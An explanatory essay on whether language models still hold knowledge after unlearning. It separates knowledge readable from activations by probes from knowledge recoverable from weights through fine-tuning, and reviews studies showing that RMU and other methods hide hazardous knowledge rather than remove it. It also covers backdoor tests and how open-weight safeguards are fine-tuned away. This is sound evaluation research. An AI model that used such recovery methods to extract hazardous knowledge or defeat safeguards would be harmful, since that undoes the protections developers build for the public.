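# When Is Knowledge Present in a Language Model? Readable from Activations versus Recoverable from Weights

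## Weights, activations and three places to look for knowledge

A large language model learns many facts, such as capitals, dates and drug doses, while being trained to continue text. People who build or regulate these models often need to establish whether a particular model holds a particular fact. For example, a developer who has trained a model to drop what it learned about culturing a pathogen will want to know, before publishing the model, whether that knowledge is gone. "Gone" can mean that nobody could read the knowledge off the model's internal computations while it handles a normal question, or that nobody with the model's files could recover the knowledge with little effort, for instance with an hour of further training. A model may meet the first condition and fail the second, so the two need separate definitions and tests.

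### Weights and activations

A model is a long list of numbers called weights, usually written θ. A model with seven billion weights is small by current standards. To run the model on a question, a computer turns the words into numbers and passes them through a stack of layers, a process called the forward pass. Each layer takes the numbers from the layer below, multiplies them by its own weights and applies a simple non-linear function. *A Separation Principle for Control in the Age of Deep Learning* (2017) gives the basic form, here in slightly different notation, as hₖ = φ(Wₖhₖ₋₁), where Wₖ stands for the weights of layer k and a common choice of φ replaces every negative number with zero. Language models follow the same pattern, but also use information from earlier words when processing each word. The intermediate numbers h are the activations. The model uses the last of them to compute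 a probability for every possible next word, and the program picks one and repeats the process.

The weights stay the same from one question to the next, while the activations exist only while the model processes a particular question. Achille, Paolini and Soatto (2019), in *Where is the Information in a Deep Neural Network?*, describe the weights as a representation of past data and the activations as a representation of new inputs. The model computes its activations only from the question and the weights, so a fact that appears in the activations but not in the question must have come from the weights. But the weights can also hold information that no ordinary question brings into the activations.

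Training sets the weights by repeatedly showing the model text and adjusting each weight slightly in the direction that makes the text more probable. Fine-tuning continues this procedure for a little longer on a much smaller collection of text, usually to change how a trained model behaves.

Most users of commercial models send text to the developer's servers and get text back, without access to the weights. An open-weight model is one whose weights the developer has published, so anyone with suitable hardware can run it, record its activations and retrain it. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) explain in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* that users can switch off any filter outside the model and fine-tune away safeguards inside it, and that the developer cannot take back the release. When outside testers found an April 2025 update of OpenAI's GPT-4o excessively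 sycophantic, the company reverted to the previous version. It cannot do that with its open-weight gpt-oss-120b, which users were downloading more than three million times a month. The best open models trail the leading proprietary ones by only several months, according to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026).

### A thousand invented birth years

Real facts are awkward to test with because a model can often partly guess them. *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?* (Deeb and Roger, 2024) gives the example of the World Health Organization's founding. Anyone who knows roughly what the organisation is can rule out nearly every date in history, and needs to have learned the answer only to choose between 1948 and 1949.

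An invented example avoids this problem. Suppose a developer makes up 1,000 people, each with a unique name, and rolls a fair four-sided die to give each a birth year: 1951, 1962, 1973 or 1984. The developer writes the results into ordinary sentences ("Tova Lindqvist was born in 1962"), with several wordings for each person, and mixes them into a model's training text. Picking one of four equally likely years takes two yes-or-no questions, or 2 bits, so the whole list contains 2,000 bits. Because the rolls were independent, neither Tova's name nor the other 999 people's years give any hint of hers. A model that never saw the sentences will be right about a quarter of the time. If a model does reliably better when the prompt contains only the question, the years must be in its weights.

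Allen-Zhu and Li (2024), in *Physics of Language Models*, trained models from scratch on invented biographies to measure how much a model can store, and found a capacity of about 2 bits per weight when each fact appeared about 1,000 times in training. At that rate, the birth years need the capacity of roughly a thousand weights. In a model with seven billion weights, their presence or absence would have no noticeable effect on general performance. *How do language models learn facts?* (2025) uses the same kind of biography because no fact in it follows from any other, which separates recall from reasoning. These biographies contain more information than a single birth year; those in *Scaling Latent Reasoning via Looped Language Models* (2025) contain about 47.6 bits per person. The closest real counterpart to the example is Deeb and Roger's Random Birthdays dataset, which pairs random names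 with random birth years and tests them with multiple-choice questions.

### Output, activations, weights

Someone who wants to know whether the model has Tova's birth year can look in three places. The obvious one is the output. They can ask the model when she was born and see whether it answers 1962.

If the model answers something else, the year may still be in the activations. To check, a tester trains a probe, a small model (often little more than a weighted sum) that predicts a fact from another model's activations. The tester trains it on some people and their years, then tests it on Tova and others who were not in its training data. If the probe picks the right year for far more than a quarter of them, the activations contain the years, regardless of what the model answered.

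If the probe fails too, the weights may still hold the year in a form that the question does not call up. Suppose the tester briefly fine-tunes the model on text that never mentions Tova, asks again, and now gets 1962, with similar success for many other people the text doesn't mention. Those years came from the original weights, because the fine-tuning text can't have supplied them.

In practice, right answers can be easier to identify from a model's activations than from its output. In *Inside-Out*, Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025) put about 1,700 factual questions to three open-weight models and sampled 1,000 answers to each question. They ranked the answers in two ways, by the probabilities the model gives in its output and by a linear probe on its activations. The probe ranked right answers above wrong ones more often than the output probabilities did, by a relative 40% on average,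 ranging from 14% for one model to 57% for another. For 9% of the questions, the probe ranked the right answer above every wrong candidate even though the model had never produced the right answer in 1,000 attempts.

That leaves two notions of presence beyond plain output. Knowledge is *readable from activations* when a limited reader, called a probe, can predict the answer from the activations the model computes on ordinary inputs, meaning questions worded as a normal user would word them. Knowledge is *recoverable from weights* when some procedure within a stated budget, given the weights but not the answers, produces the answers. The procedure can't be given the answers because anyone can teach a model 1,000 birth years by showing them to it. The budget must be stated because calling knowledge recoverable is not very informative unless we know how much effort recovery takes.

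### Unlearning and the model that was never taught

Both notions get most of their use in judging machine unlearning, which *Hidden not Deleted* (2026) describes as removing the effects of chosen training data or knowledge without training a replacement from scratch. The data whose knowledge should go is the forget set, and the data whose knowledge should stay is the retain set. In the example the forget set is the 1,000 birth years and the retain set might be a sample of general educational text. One simple method, gradient difference, trains the model further on the loss

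−L(forget) + α·L(retain),

where L measures how badly the model predicts a body of text. Minimising this makes the model worse at the birth years and keeps it good at the rest, and the developer sets α according to how much damage to the rest is tolerable.

A successfully unlearned model should perform on the forget set like a never-taught reference model, one trained in the same way but without that set. Golatkar, Achille and Soatto (2019) used such a model as their gold standard in *Eternal Sunshine of the Spotless Net*. In one experiment they took a network that recognised the faces of ten celebrities and tried to make it forget 100 pictures of one of them. A network retrained without those pictures misclassified only 15.3% of them, because it had learned the face from other photographs. With the birth years, the reference model scores about 25%, so a model that scores 0% after unlearning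 must still be using the right answers to avoid them.

### Counting in bits

Information theory, which Shannon (1948), in *A Mathematical Theory of Communication*, founded, makes this exact. The entropy of an uncertain quantity Y is

H(Y) = −Σ p(y)·log₂ p(y),

the average number of bits it takes to settle what Y is. For one birth year each of the four terms is ¼ × 2, and the total is 2 bits. The mutual information between Y and something else, Z, is the drop in that uncertainty once Z is known:

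I(Y; Z) = H(Y) − H(Y | Z).

If Z is the news that Tova was born before 1970, two possible years remain, so 1 bit of uncertainty is left and the mutual information is 1 bit. Z can also be the model's activations or all of its weights. Deeb and Roger define complete removal as zero mutual information between the weights and the answer after unlearning. In the example, this means that the weights would not be predictably different if the die had come up differently for Tova.

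Mutual information relates quantities that could have had other values, but a finished model has just one set of weights. Achille and colleagues warn that, for this kind of reason, standard measures can become degenerate for a trained network. Here, the die could have produced any of 4¹⁰⁰⁰ lists of birth years. The developer trained on one of them, so it makes sense to ask how far the weights narrow down which one.

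Mutual information also ignores how hard the information is to extract. A scrambled copy of the list counts as much as a plain one, provided it can be unscrambled in principle. Golatkar and colleagues listed this among the drawbacks of their own approach, because it assumes an attacker who can apply arbitrarily complex procedures to the weights.

No one can compute the mutual information directly for billions of weights, but a tester can measure how often some reader, be it the model's own output or a probe, picks the right year. Call that accuracy a. Once the reader has named a year, two uncertainties remain. One is whether the guess is right, which is worth H(a) = −a·log₂ a − (1−a)·log₂(1−a) bits, the binary entropy. The other arises only when the guess is wrong, a fraction 1 − a of the time: which of the other three years is it? If errors spread evenly, that costs log₂ 3, or about 1.58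 bits. Subtracting both from the original 2 bits gives

bits per question = 2 − H(a) − (1 − a)·log₂ 3.

| Accuracy | Bits per question | Bits over 1,000 people |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 2 | 2,000 |
| 88% | 1.28 | 1,280 |
| 50% | 0.21 | 208 |
| 31.2% | 0.014 | 14 |
| 25% | 0 | 0 |
| 0% | 0.42 | 415 |

The scale is far from linear. A reader that is right half the time has extracted only about a tenth of the available information. The 31.2% is the best accuracy Deeb and Roger measured on their random birthdays with a model that had never learned them, after training it on other people's birthdays. They kept the highest score from a range of training settings, on test sets of 157 questions, so some of the excess over 25% is probably luck, but this hardly matters because 31.2% corresponds to only 0.014 bits.

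The same formula is standard in research on brain–computer interfaces, where it measures how much information a user conveys with each selection. Speier, Arnold and Pouratian (2013), in *Evaluating True BCI Communication Rate through Mutual Information and Language Models*, criticise it for assuming that all options are equally likely, that selections are independent and that all wrong options are equally likely when an error occurs. The die guarantees the first two assumptions for the birth years. The third can fail, for example if a model tends to be off by one option, but the formula then gives a lower bound, because it leaves out what a wrong guess reveals about the right answer.

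The bottom row of the table is correct, because a reader that is always wrong still rules out one of the four years. *Effect of Distracting Background Speech in an Auditory Brain–Computer Interface* also has four options, but it sets the figure to zero when accuracy is 25% or lower. That is reasonable for a communication device, but in unlearning it would discard evidence, because accuracy well below chance is a trace of the forget set.

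### Where the distinction came from

Researchers distinguished hiding knowledge from removing it before the current interest in language models. In 2019, Golatkar and colleagues, working with small image classifiers, asked whether a digit recogniser that no longer has "9" among its possible answers has forgotten the digit or merely suppresses it in the output. They tried several simple remedies, including deleting a class from the final layer, and then retrained each network on the forgotten images. The networks treated this way quickly regained perfect performance. Networks whose weights had been perturbed with noise took longer, closer to the time needed by a network that had never seen the images. A sequel, *Forgetting Outside the Box* (Golatkar, Achille and Soatto, 2020), derived bounds on what an attacker can extract from the weights and from the outputs, and held that merely changing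 the activations is "not proper forgetting". By "activations" it meant the network's final outputs, not its inner layers, so it contrasted the outputs with the weights, the outermost and innermost of the three places.

The question of whether unlearning removes knowledge or only hides it returned with language models in 2024, when the main concern had shifted from privacy to dangerous knowledge. Retraining a model from scratch on filtered text was expensive, and unlearning promised a stronger assurance than teaching a model to refuse. Early results were discouraging. Deeb and Roger recount that one team trained a model to forget the Harry Potter books, and another recovered information from it by methods that included changing the format of the questions. In their own test, Deeb and Roger retrained models on some of the forgotten facts to see whether others returned, and the results suggested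 that in most cases the knowledge had been hidden rather than removed. They also observed that probes can miss knowledge held in the weights. Probes do poorly on models treated with RMU, an unlearning method that disturbs the activations on hazardous prompts, but hand-crafted prompts can still extract the hazardous knowledge.

The vocabulary has not settled since. *Do LLMs Really Forget?* (2026) defines true unlearning as making knowledge unrecoverable from outputs and hidden representations, but its definition doesn't cover the weights. *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (2026) also defines true forgetting by outputs and representations, but then claims that it withstands an attacker who has the weights. That doesn't follow if weights can store knowledge that isn't detectable in the representations. *A Lie Detector Test for Language Models* (2026) counts knowledge as erased when no prompt,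 password or trigger brings it back, but acknowledges that a model can relearn some of it through light fine-tuning. If the fine-tuning data doesn't contain the answers, the knowledge that comes back was already recoverable from the weights.

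## Knowledge that can be read from activations

Knowledge counts as readable from activations when a reader with limited abilities can predict the answer from them, so the definition must specify the reader's limits. Mutual information sets no such limits. *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints* (Xu, Zhao and colleagues, 2020) defines a measure of information that includes them. In the paper's example, an opponent's encrypted messages have high mutual information with the opponent's plans but are useless to a reader who can't decrypt them.

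### Usable information

Usable information keeps the form of Shannon's measure and restricts who does the reading:

I_V(h → Y) = H_V(Y | ∅) − H_V(Y | h).

Y is the answer, here the birth year of a randomly chosen person, and h is the activations the model computes on a question about that person. V is the class of allowed readers, for example all linear probes. Each reader takes the activations and returns a probability for every possible answer. Its loss is −log₂ p bits, where p is the probability it gave to the right answer, so the loss is 0 bits if p is 1, 1 bit if p is ½, and 2 bits if p is ¼. H_V(Y | h) is the lowest average loss that readers in V can reach. ∅ means that the reader gets no activations, so H_V(Y | ∅) is the lowest average loss they can reach without them. Subtracting H_V(Y | h) from H_V(Y | ∅) gives the number of bits by which the activations reduce the lowest average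 loss.

For the invented birth years, a reader without access to the activations can do no better than give each year a probability of ¼, which gives a log loss of 2 bits per person. If the best linear probe gives the right year a probability of 70% for every person, its loss is 0.51 bits, so the usable information is 1.49 bits per person.

V has to be stated because the same activations can provide no usable information under one choice of V and complete information under another. Suppose two of the activations are always +1 or −1. They have the same sign for people born before 1970 and opposite signs for people born later, and all four combinations are equally common. A linear probe has to base its probabilities on a weighted sum of the two numbers, and no weighted sum brings its average log loss below 1 bit, the loss from giving each period a probability of ½. The usable information about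 the period is therefore exactly 0 bits for linear probes, but 1 bit for readers that can multiply the two numbers.

Xu and colleagues prove that usable information equals mutual information when V contains every possible reader, and that it is zero for every V when h and Y are independent. Processing a signal can increase its usable information about something else, as decryption does, but can never increase its mutual information. A layer of a language model can therefore make a year readable by a linear probe even if no linear probe could read it from the layer below. A layer can also add information from its weights, which is how the year first enters the activations.

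In practice a tester doesn't know the best reader in V, so they train one on some examples and measure its average loss on others. Xu and colleagues show that the error in this estimate shrinks as examples accumulate and grows with the richness of V. An overconfident probe can even produce a negative estimate of the information. Suppose a probe picks the right year for half of the test people but always puts 97% probability on its choice and 1% on each alternative. Its average loss is 3.3 bits, which is higher than a blind reader's, even though its choices contain 0.21 bits of information each by the accuracy formula in the previous section. It is therefore useful to compute both the loss-based and the accuracy-based estimates.

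### What the question contains and what it doesn't

Much probing research looks for properties of the input, such as whether the subject of a sentence is plural. There is little doubt that the activations contain this information. *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* (Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues, 2025) proves that in standard language models two different prompts almost surely produce different activations at the last position. The proof treats the activations as a smooth function of the weights. Two given prompts can then collide only for an infinitely thin set of weight values. Random initialisation has zero probability of landing in that set, and gradient descent doesn't move the weights into it. The paper also reports billions of comparisons on six models, with no collisions. A collision can still be created deliberately, for example by giving two words identical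 starting vectors, and rounding the numbers can produce others.

Nikolaou and colleagues also recover prompts in practice. Models process text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and the activations at each token depend only on that token and the ones before it. Their algorithm tries candidates for the first token until one reproduces the recorded activations, then repeats this for each later token. This requires the activations at every position. In principle the last position alone determines the prompt, but they leave an efficient method for recovering it from there to future work. *Recovering Input Text from Hidden States* (2026) likewise identifies the difficulty as computing the prompt efficiently. *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues, 2026) notes that probing research has concentrated on information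 that is easy to access, since the input is always present in the activations.

Birth years are different because a question like "When was Tova Lindqvist born?" contains a name but no year. A never-taught reference model would have the same activations on this question whichever year the die had assigned, so they are independent of the year and the usable information is zero for every V. If a reader can use a taught model's activations to predict the birth years of people it has no other information about, those years must have come from the model's weights.

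The condition about other information is needed because the activations identify the name, so a reader with its own copy of the list could look up every year and score 100% even on the never-taught model. Training a probe on all 1,000 people can create such a copy. In a typical model with seven billion weights, each position in each layer has 4,096 activations, so even a linear probe can fit any assignment of years to 1,000 names. The test therefore has to use facts held out of the probe's training, since a perfect score on the people used for training is not evidence that the model knows the years.

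Testing on held-out facts also answers a common objection to powerful probes, that they may learn the task themselves instead of reading the model. Random birth years have no pattern to learn, so a very flexible probe can memorise those in its training data, but this doesn't help it predict anyone else's. The objection is stronger for real subjects, where learning some facts makes others easier to guess.

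### Running the test

A tester first asks about each person in a few ordinary wordings and records the activations in every layer at the last token of the name and the last token of the question. The position can matter because, in "Tova Lindqvist was born in", the activations at the name can't depend on which fact the sentence will ask for. With 32 layers and two positions, the tester has 64 sets of activations to examine.

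The tester next splits the people into three groups, for example 600 for training, 200 for choosing among probes and 200 for the final test. All wordings about one person must go into the same group. Otherwise the probe can learn Tova's year from one wording and repeat it on another. The tester trains a probe on each of the 64 sets, picks the one that scores best on the second group and tests it once on the third. Picking the best probe on the final test group would inflate the result. On 200 people, a probe that guesses at random typically scores within three percentage points of 25%, but the best of 64 independent random probes would score about 32%.

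The obvious probe has four outputs, one for each year. Gekhman and colleagues instead use a probe that takes the activations on a question and a proposed answer together, and classifies the answer as right or wrong. A tester could apply it to Tova with each of the four years and take the year with the highest score. This can succeed where the four-output probe fails, because it only needs the activations for correct answers to share some feature, rather than to represent each year differently.

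Gekhman and colleagues train their probe mostly on questions the model answers correctly, because they reason that a probe can learn how a model represents right answers only from cases where the model has them. After unlearning, the forget set may contain few such cases. The tester can then train the probe on facts the model was supposed to keep and test it on facts the model was supposed to lose, but the probe may miss the latter if unlearning has changed how the model encodes them.

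Two controls help interpret the probe's score. In one, the tester shuffles the birth years among the training people, trains a new probe and scores it on the real years of the test people. A score clearly above 25% indicates a fault in the procedure. The other control repeats the whole test on never-taught reference models, which can expose problems that shuffling misses. For example, if the 1,000 people were real, their names would hint at their birth years, since Ethels tend to be older than Kaylas. Shuffling breaks this link, so the shuffled control would stay at 25% even though the link raised the real probe's score. The link would raise the score on a never-taught model just as much, so the second control would reveal the effect.

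In *Probe-Geometry Alignment*, Rupa and Andy (2026) show how large such effects can be. They trained probes to distinguish texts that a model has memorised, such as the opening of a software licence, from paraphrases that it has not, and tested each probe on a text left out of its training. Probes trained on shuffled labels scored about 50%, the level expected by chance. But probes trained to distinguish two sets of paraphrases, neither of them memorised, reached about 70% in the middle layers of one model and 80% in another. Comparing the main result only with the shuffled labels would have wrongly attributed this extra accuracy to memorisation. After subtracting the accuracy of the paraphrase probes, Rupa and Andy still found a difference of 19 to 35 percentage points, averaged over layers, in three models. In a version of the test with seven texts, the difference was 32 points for the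 smallest model and 19 points for the same model with random, untrained weights.

### Why zero is the wrong target

Bhattacharjee, Farazi and colleagues (2026) argue in *Forgetting by Rewriting* that an unlearned model's probe score should be compared with the scores of models retrained without the forgotten data, rather than with zero or chance. They train several such models from scratch, varying only the random seed, and run the same probe on every layer of each. ProbeGap is the difference between the unlearned model's score at a layer and the retrained models' average score at that layer. A score well above the retrained range means that unlearning has only hidden the data, while a score well below it means that unlearning has removed more than retraining would, which is also a detectable trace.

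In one experiment, they planted a backdoor by stamping a pattern on 1% of the training images and relabelling those images, so that the trained network responded to the pattern whatever else the picture showed. After they edited the last layer, the pattern worked on at most 7.8% of images. They then trained a new output layer on the activations just before the edit, and the pattern worked on 94%, 100% and 73% of images for three types of pattern. The same procedure gave 1.5%, 58% and 2.4% on a clean network, which had never been trained on the patterns. A tester who expected a clean network to score near zero would have wrongly concluded that this one had a backdoor for the second pattern.

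Yong, Ong and Chan (2026), in *Erased, but Not Gone*, report a similar comparison for ordinary unlearning. They took a network that sorts small photographs into ten classes and applied several published methods to make it forget aeroplanes. They then replaced the output layer with a new linear one and trained only that layer on all ten classes.

| Network | Aeroplanes, own output | Aeroplanes, linear probe | Other classes, linear probe |
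|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 98.7% | 98.2% | 98.1% |
| Retrained without aeroplanes | 0% | 45.1% | 98.3% |
| SCRUB | 0% | 46.0% | 98.1% |
| UNSIR | 0% | 54.2% | 23.9% |
| SSD | 0% | 70.2% | 97.4% |
| Amnesiac | 0% | 74.7% | 97.5% |
| POUR-P | 0% | 83.4% | 98.1% |

Judged by their outputs, all the treated networks have completely forgotten aeroplanes, but their probe scores differ. The probe was trained on labelled aeroplanes, so some of its success is new learning. It scores 45% even on the retrained network, because features learned from birds and ships are useful for aeroplanes too. It scores far higher on SSD, Amnesiac and POUR-P. UNSIR comes closer to the retrained network's score, but only by badly damaging the rest of the network. SCRUB matches that score almost exactly, but when Yong and colleagues compared the overall arrangement of the activations, they found SCRUB much less similar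 to retrained networks than these are to one another (0.52 against 0.80, where 1 means identical).

Bhattacharjee and colleagues tried 14 methods for making a small network forget the handwritten digit 3. Almost all brought its accuracy on that digit to 0.6% or less, but none of the approximate methods gave results within the range of five retrained networks on every probe. Neither study tested language models. The reference is simpler for birth years than for images. Nothing else in the training data helps predict a birth year, so models that were never taught it should score about 25% in every layer.

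A score well below the reference is as suspicious as one above it, because a tester can reverse the probe's predictions. Rupa and Andy trained models so that a probe could no longer pick out memorised text, and newly trained probes then got almost every label wrong. They therefore recommend reporting whichever is higher, the accuracy or one minus the accuracy. This correction raises the scores that can occur by chance. When they also took the best of five layers, one in twenty shuffled-label runs scored 92.9% or more.

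### Why the output can be silent

A model can compute a year in its inner layers and still not output it, because the output layer can discard information. The output layer multiplies the last activations by a matrix W to get a score for every possible next token, then converts the scores into probabilities. Adding the same amount to every score leaves the probabilities unchanged. So if moving the activations in some direction v raises all scores equally, information stored along v has no effect on the output.

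*Do LLMs Really Forget?* turns this into a theorem. Let S be the secret, μ the average position along v that goes with each value of S, and τ² the variance of random noise along v. Let ε measure how far the output layer is from ignoring v completely. Under the theorem's assumptions about the noise, the information about S in the output token is at most

ε² · Var(μ),

while the information about S in the activations is at least

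½ · log(1 + N(μ)/τ²),

where N(μ), the entropy power, measures how widely μ is spread. The output layer determines ε, and the layers below determine μ and τ. The output can therefore contain nothing about the secret while the activations contain as much as one likes.

The lower bound assumes that the secret varies continuously. With only four possible years, N(μ) is zero and the bound gives no information, but a direct calculation leads to the same conclusion. Suppose the lower layers place people born in 1951, 1962, 1973 and 1984 at −3, −1, 1 and 3 along an ignored direction, with noise of standard deviation 0.3. Taking the nearest of the four positions gives the right year more than 99.9% of the time, although the output contains no information about the year.

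An image classifier with ten classes and 512 activations in its last layer must have at least 502 independent directions in that layer that have no effect on its output. A language model usually has more possible tokens than activations, so it may have no directions with exactly zero effect, only some with almost none. The theorem shows that a model's activations can contain knowledge in full while its outputs show none of it, but it doesn't establish that any unlearning method works this way. Bhattacharjee and colleagues prove a more general version. For any model, one can build another whose hidden layer also contains all the original model's features, connected to the output by weights of zero. The two models give identical outputs on every input, so no test of outputs alone can tell them apart.

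Something similar happens in models that haven't been trained to forget anything. Gekhman and colleagues asked Gemma 2 9B which company makes the Volvo B58, a bus. B58 is also the name of a BMW engine, and the model gave "BMW" a probability of 76% and "Volvo" about 1%. In 1,000 attempts, it never produced "Volvo Buses", the answer in the dataset. But the linear probe ranked "Volvo Buses" first and "Volvo" second, ahead of all four wrong candidates. The study tested three models on facts about spouses, manufacturers, record labels and authors, and the probe beat every output-based score for each kind of fact in each model. Among the output-based scores, asking the model directly whether a proposed answer was true worked better than measuring the probability of producing that answer, so users can get some of what a model fails to state by asking differently.

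This kind of hidden knowledge is of limited practical use because the probe can only judge answers it is given. When Gekhman and colleagues used the probe to choose among the model's own 1,000 attempts, accuracy rose from 21.2% to 23.7%. It reached 32.0% only when they manually added the right answer wherever it was missing. If there are only four possible birth years, judging each one is as good as reading the answer directly, but nobody can list all the candidates for a ten-page laboratory protocol.

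### Linear probes and text-generating probes

The choice of tool for reading activations has mattered most in judging RMU, an unlearning method that disturbs activations on hazardous prompts. *The WMDP Benchmark* (2024) introduced RMU and a multiple-choice test of hazardous knowledge. *Prompt Attacks Reveal Superficial Knowledge Removal in Unlearning Methods* (Jang, Hossain and colleagues, 2025) applied linear probes to every layer of Zephyr-7B, which answers 66.5% of the biology questions correctly before unlearning. After RMU the probes retrieved no meaningful information, so by this test the knowledge was no longer readable. This agreed with the original 2024 result.

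*Do LLMs Really Forget?* reached the opposite conclusion using probes that generate answers token by token. The researchers trained a separate copy of the unlearned model's output layer on each layer's activations to produce the forgotten answers. They trained on 80% of the forget questions and tested on the other 20%, repeating this for several unlearning methods on three benchmarks.

TOFU consists of questions about invented authors, and the forget set in this study had 400 questions about 20 of them. For almost every method, the probes recovered more from the inner layers than the output showed. MUSE-News contains 100 news passages to continue and 100 questions about news stories. The probes recovered passages from several layers even where the output had almost stopped reproducing them, and on the questions they recovered more from the final layers than the output showed. For WMDP, the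 experimenters turned the multiple-choice biology questions into open ones and had a language model grade the answers. Three methods scored close to zero at the output, but the probes still recovered substantial content. RMU had the lowest multiple-choice accuracy of the methods compared, 31.2% against 41.6% and 42.5% for two others, but the new probes recovered considerably more from it than from those two.

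In several of these cases, the unlearned models still showed the knowledge in their output. On the MUSE-News questions, the original model scored 63.7 and the unlearned models scored between 38.7 and 53.4. The contrast between knowledge missing from the output and knowledge still readable from activations holds better for the news passages, where three of the five methods reduced the output score from 56.3 to 0.3 or less.

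A more serious problem is that the study reports no results for a model never trained on the TOFU data, or for probes trained on shuffled labels. Without these controls, it is hard to tell how much of the probes' performance comes from knowledge in the activations and how much from the probes' own training. TOFU has about 20 questions per author, so a random split puts roughly 16 of them in the probe's training data, and a probe trained on those 16 answers can predict some of the rest reasonably well. The probes are also large. An output layer for Zephyr-7B has about 131 million parameters, while a linear probe with four outputs has about 16,000.

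The problem appears in one of the study's examples, a question about the year in which Paul O'Grady hosted the stag party of Elton John and David Furnish. Three unlearned models answered 2004, 2001 and 2000, while the probes on layer 28, three layers below the last, gave the correct 2005. But the couple's civil partnership in December 2005 was reported around the world, so a model that had never seen the article in the forget set might well have given the same answer.

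The new probes are also less different from linear ones than the contrast suggests, because, as the study describes them, they still apply a single linear map at each step. Their advantage is that they read at every token of the answer, with the part already written fed back through the model. This could help a great deal with a long answer, but it should make little difference for a birth year, where the four options diverge at one digit. The results are good evidence that multiple-choice probes can miss content in the activations. How much of that content came from the forget set will be unclear until someone runs the same probes on models that were never taught that set.

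### What a failed probe leaves open

Suppose linear probes on the birth years score 25% on 200 held-out people. Given sampling error, their true accuracy could still be as high as about 31%, which by the accuracy formula corresponds to 0.013 bits per person. This is a strong result about what these probes extract from these layers, at these positions and with these wordings, but another reader might extract more, as the example with the two signs showed.

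Knowledge that a linear probe can barely detect at one layer can be much easier to read at the next. In the experiment with the digit 3, Bhattacharjee and colleagues edited one layer to remove the directions that best distinguished the forgotten digit. A linear probe could then explain only 1.4% of the variation between forgotten and retained images at that layer, but 46% one layer later. The next layer had recomputed the distinction from information the edit left in place.

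A model also doesn't necessarily depend on the direction that a probe reads. Rupa and Andy took the layer of a small language model where their probe worked best and removed the direction that distinguished memorised texts. The probe's advantage over its control at that layer fell from 64 percentage points to 16, but the model still recited the texts almost as well as before.

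## Knowledge that can be recovered from the weights

When a probe fails, the answer may still be in the weights. The strictest definition of removal, Deeb and Roger's zero mutual information, applies to them directly. If the World Health Organization had begun in 1949 instead of 1948 and all the training text said so, the weights after unlearning may differ from the real ones only by chance, since training involves random choices such as the order of the texts. With U for the unlearning procedure, Y for the answer and θ for the weights before unlearning, the condition is

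I(U(θ); Y) = 0.

This definition works only for answers that nobody could infer from the rest of the training text. Suppose the retain set mentions that the organisation turned 50 in 1998. Even if a model was never taught the founding year, its weights would then depend on it, and unlearning could reduce that dependence to zero only by damaging knowledge that should stay. Deeb and Roger therefore restrict the definition to facts that are practically impossible to guess, such as the invented birth years.

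In 2019, Golatkar and colleagues dealt with the same problem by comparing the unlearned model with one that was never trained on the data to be forgotten. They use the term "readout" for anything an attacker might compute from the weights, such as the error rate on certain images or the time the network takes to relearn them. Unlearning succeeds against a readout if its results have the same probability distribution for both models, if necessary after adding noise to both. They also prove that if the weights themselves meet this condition, every readout does too, so there is no need to list possible attacks.

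Adding enough noise to every weight meets this standard, but it also destroys everything else the model knows. With less noise, some information may survive, and Golatkar and colleagues calculate upper limits on how much. For their image networks, the limits ranged from 3,000 to 458,000 nats (one nat is 1.44 bits). The 1,000 birth years amount to about 1,400 nats, so the whole list could survive even under the lowest limit.

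### From weights to outputs

In their 2020 sequel, Golatkar and colleagues arrange the quantities in a chain:

forget set → trained weights → weights after unlearning → outputs on chosen inputs.

Each item depends on the forget set only through the item before it. A standard theorem, the data-processing inequality, guarantees that information about the forget set can shrink along such a chain but can't grow:

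I(Y; outputs) ≤ I(Y; weights after unlearning).

The same inequality holds for the inner activations h, so if a probe can read Tova's year from h, the weights must contain it.

The weights can contain much more information than the outputs show. In a large network, many changes to the weights leave the outputs on every test input the same. Golatkar and colleagues call this freedom a null space. A different forget set (the data to be removed) may leave the weights at a different point in this space, and an attacker who has the weights could exploit that difference.

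A neuron, one of the units that make up a layer, might have an activation of zero on every ordinary question. The model multiplies that zero by the neuron's outgoing weights, so those weights can take any values without affecting the result. In a model with seven billion weights, such a neuron might have 4,096 outgoing weights. Someone could use the first 1,000 to store the birth years of 1,000 people, in alphabetical order by name, with 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4 each standing for a different year. The list would not appear in the outputs or inner activations on any ordinary question, but anyone who knew the arrangement could read it from the weights file.

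Golatkar and colleagues conclude that a standard based on the weights may be too strict, and they derive separate limits for an attacker who can only submit inputs. These limits grow with the number of inputs instead of the number of weights, and were orders of magnitude lower in their experiments. They leave open whether an attacker with unlimited inputs could eventually work out every weight. That question matters only while the developer keeps the weights private, because an attacker can read published weights directly.

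### An encrypted list

The strict definition also counts information that nobody can use. Suppose the developer encrypts the list with a strong public-key cipher before writing it into the silent neuron. Anyone can encrypt with the public key, but decrypting takes the private key. The developer stores the public key next to the encrypted list and destroys the private key.

The mutual information between the weights and the birth years is still the full 2,000 bits, because no two lists have the same encrypted form. A reader with unlimited computing power could encrypt all 4¹⁰⁰⁰ possible lists, a number with 603 digits, and see which one matches. But as long as the cipher is secure, no computationally feasible procedure can recover even one year. Like the intercepted messages in Xu and colleagues' example, the encrypted list contains almost no usable information.

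Changing the cipher can change the mutual information without making any difference to a real attacker. If the developer scrambles the list with 2,000 random bits and then destroys those bits, every possible list fits the result equally well, so the mutual information is zero. If the developer uses a random 256-bit secret key, the mutual information is at least 1,744 bits, because a reader who learned the key would know the whole list.

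However, almost none of those 1,744 bits are about any one person. Decrypting with every possible key would give each of the four years for Tova about equally often. A reader with unlimited computing power would need to know the years of a little over 128 people, at 2 bits each, to identify the key and decrypt the rest. To a real attacker, the neuron's numbers look random whichever cipher the developer chose, even though by the strict definition the model could contain the whole list or none of it.

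### Recovery within a budget

A practical definition has to limit what the attacker can do. Golatkar and colleagues suggested in 2019 that future work should consider only realistic readouts. Brimhall, Mathew and colleagues (2025), in *Mirror Mirror on the Wall, Have I Forgotten it All?*, borrow a limit from cryptography. In their test, an adversary has to decide whether a model was unlearned or retrained without the forget set. Unlearning succeeds if no efficient algorithm does noticeably better than guessing. The adversary gets the weights in one version of the test and only the outputs in another. All four unlearning methods they tried on a small image classifier failed the test.

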